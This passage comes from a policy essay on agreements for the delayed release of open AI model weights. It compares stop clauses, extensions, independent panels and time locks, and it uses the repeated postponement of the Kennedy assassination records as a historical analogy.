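The two plans treat an unfinished test in opposite ways. If a release has to wait for a pass, a slow evaluator can hold up the schedule, and so can a sharer who supplies the model late. If the release goes ahead when the testing deadline is missed, the sharer gains nothing by stalling, but an understaffed evaluator may let a dangerous model through.

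Most of the relevant criticism predates the October proposal and is about open weights in general. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. MacCarthy wants mandatory tests and a ban on models that fail, and thinks a ban could work because most people get weights through platforms and cloud companies that the law can reach. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* objects that a test of the original model could be out of date within days, once users have modified it. An evaluator could partly address this by removing the safeguards and retraining the model before testing it.

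The evaluator could also protect established companies from competition. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model may pass it. A safe harbour that encouraged laboratories to set such thresholds together could make this worse.

The American government would have to build much of this from scratch. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the government's voluntary safety review exempted American open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework.

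### The Kennedy assassination records

The United States has tried setting a fixed release date with a power to postpone it. In October 1992, Congress passed a law requiring the government to publish all its records on President John F. Kennedy's assassination within 25 years. The president could withhold a record after 26 October 2017 only by certifying that publishing it would cause identifiable harm to defence, intelligence, law enforcement or foreign relations, and that this harm outweighed the public interest.

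| Date | What the president did | New deadline for what remained |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2017 | Donald Trump released about 2,900 records and gave agencies more time to review the rest | 26 April 2018 |
| 26 April 2018 | Trump released about 19,000 more, many with passages blacked out | 26 October 2021 |
| 22 October 2021 | Joe Biden postponed again, citing the pandemic's effect on the review | December 2021 for some, December 2022 for others |
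| 15 December 2022 | Biden released about 13,000 more | 30 June 2023 for records under further review |
| 30 June 2023 | Biden made what he called his final certification | None, but agencies' plans listed events that would end the secrecy |
| 18 March 2025 | Trump released the remaining classified records | None for most, though courts had sealed a few |

The agencies had 25 years to prepare but still asked for more time in the final days. Trump said he had to accept their request because the alternative was "potentially irreversible harm" to national security. A sharer of weights would make much the same argument. The last large release came more than seven years late.

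The law set a demanding standard, but it let the president apply it to his own government's records without anyone else's agreement. It didn't limit how many times he could postpone release or for how long. An independent board reviewed the records in the 1990s and pressed agencies to open them, but it closed in 1998, nineteen years before the deadline. A panel that supervises the release of weights would need to outlast the final deposit.

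The deadline forced repeated reviews and made each postponement public, and by 2023 about 99 percent of the collection was open. But the records that stayed secret longest were the ones the agencies most wanted to keep secret, so a schedule for releasing weights could be met about as often and still fail for the one model that mattered.

Both sides of the dispute could also cite the events of 2025. The release exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, some of them still alive, and nobody could undo that. A month earlier, the FBI said it had found about 2,400 records it had never added to the collection, the archival equivalent of an undeclared model.

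### Five ways to write a stop clause

A stop clause has to specify who can use it, on what grounds and for how long. The possible abuses described below for each design come from reasoning about how it would apply to model weights.

| Design | Who could abuse it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The sharer can veto | The sharer | Cite safety whenever a model is too valuable to release |
| An independent panel decides | Whoever appoints, funds or sits on the panel | Stop a competitor's release, or starve the panel of staff |
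| Sharer and recipient must both agree to stop | The recipient, or both together | Demand payment to agree, or keep a model from everyone else |
| One extension of fixed length | The sharer | Take the extension every time |
| The sharer substitutes a safer version | The sharer | Remove much more than the danger |

A veto would at least leave the decision to the people who know the model best, and developers do sometimes hold back their own products. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the heads of both companies pointed in November to their decisions to pause testing and releases. But pausing a new product costs a company sales, while withholding an old model from a rival protects them, and even sincere developers can find it easier to believe in caution when it is profitable. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest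 problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe points to this conflict of interest, though he thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere.

A panel removes that conflict only if the sharer can't choose its members or control what evidence it sees. The panel needs to test the model during the lag, so the agreement should require the sharer to provide access from the first day. As with other triggers, the release should go ahead unless the panel votes by a deadline to stop it.

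If a release needs approval from both the sharer and the recipient, the sharer can veto it. If both must instead approve a decision to stop the release, the recipient will normally agree only when it fears the model too, which is a good sign that the danger is real. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that the United States and China share an interest in preventing a serious accident with open weights, and suggest a joint technical working group. They think open weights suit such cooperation because each country can inspect them without trusting the other. Before a delayed release, however, the recipient can't inspect the weights, so it would need a neutral tester. A release to the public has no obvious recipient to give consent.

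When the recipient is a rival state, the clause should also bar stops based on dangers that both sides accepted when they signed. Anthropic worries that authoritarian governments could use advanced AI for military superiority or repression, and considers it irrelevant whether the weights are open. That concern is a reason not to sign an agreement with such a government, but it shouldn't be grounds for a stop, because it would apply every month.

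### One extension, with a lock behind it

A single extension limits how much the sharer can gain by raising a false alarm. The safety it adds depends on who might attack. Suppose someone finds a new danger on the due date and defenders start working on protection that day. Under the rates in the main example of *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sophisticated adversaries would already have a 61 percent chance of holding a substitute. The table applies those rates to extensions of different lengths and assumes that opportunistic attackers must wait for the release.

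| Extension | Chance that protection comes before opportunistic attackers get the model | Chance that it comes before sophisticated adversaries have an equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 19% | 7% |
| 3 months | 46% | 16% |
| 6 months | 71% | 23% |
| 12 months | 92% | 27% |

An extension therefore helps mainly against opportunistic attackers. It can also eliminate the recipient's entire benefit from the schedule. A recipient that would trail by 14 months unaided gains two months from a twelve-month lag, so a three-month extension would leave it with no gain.

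With monthly releases, if the model due on 1 June 2028 is too dangerous, the one due in July probably is too, because it is newer. If each model could have its own three-month extension, the sharer could permanently increase the lag from 12 months to 15. The agreement could instead allow one extension per danger. The models due in June, July and August would then be released on 1 September, along with September's. The recipient would fall at most 15 months behind and then return to 12. The sharer could still try to describe an old danger as a new one, so a panel would have to judge whether the danger was new.

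The sharer could make the wait easier for the recipient by delivering a safer substitute on time and the original when the extension ended. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports a tiered approach that ties access to demonstrated safety, and *Position* (2025) proposes making frontier laboratories release small "analog" models. A small model might satisfy researchers, but it would do little for a state that was promised the original. The agreement could require the substitute to match the original on agreed tests outside the dangerous area. This would be hard if the dangerous area were hacking, because finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it. Training the substitute to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't be enough, since the recipient could undo that training.

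Whether any of these clauses can work depends on the device. Nobody can halt a time lock once the recipient has it, so a stop clause needs key-holders who can withhold the key. An agreement could combine the two devices. The key-holders would release the model after twelve months unless the panel ordered an extension, and a time lock on a second copy of the key would open after fifteen. The sharer then couldn't turn one extension into five, as two presidents did with the Kennedy records. But the model would come out after fifteen months even if it was still too dangerous. To be able to stop it permanently, the parties would have to leave out the time lock and trust the key-holders to resist the sharer indefinitely.
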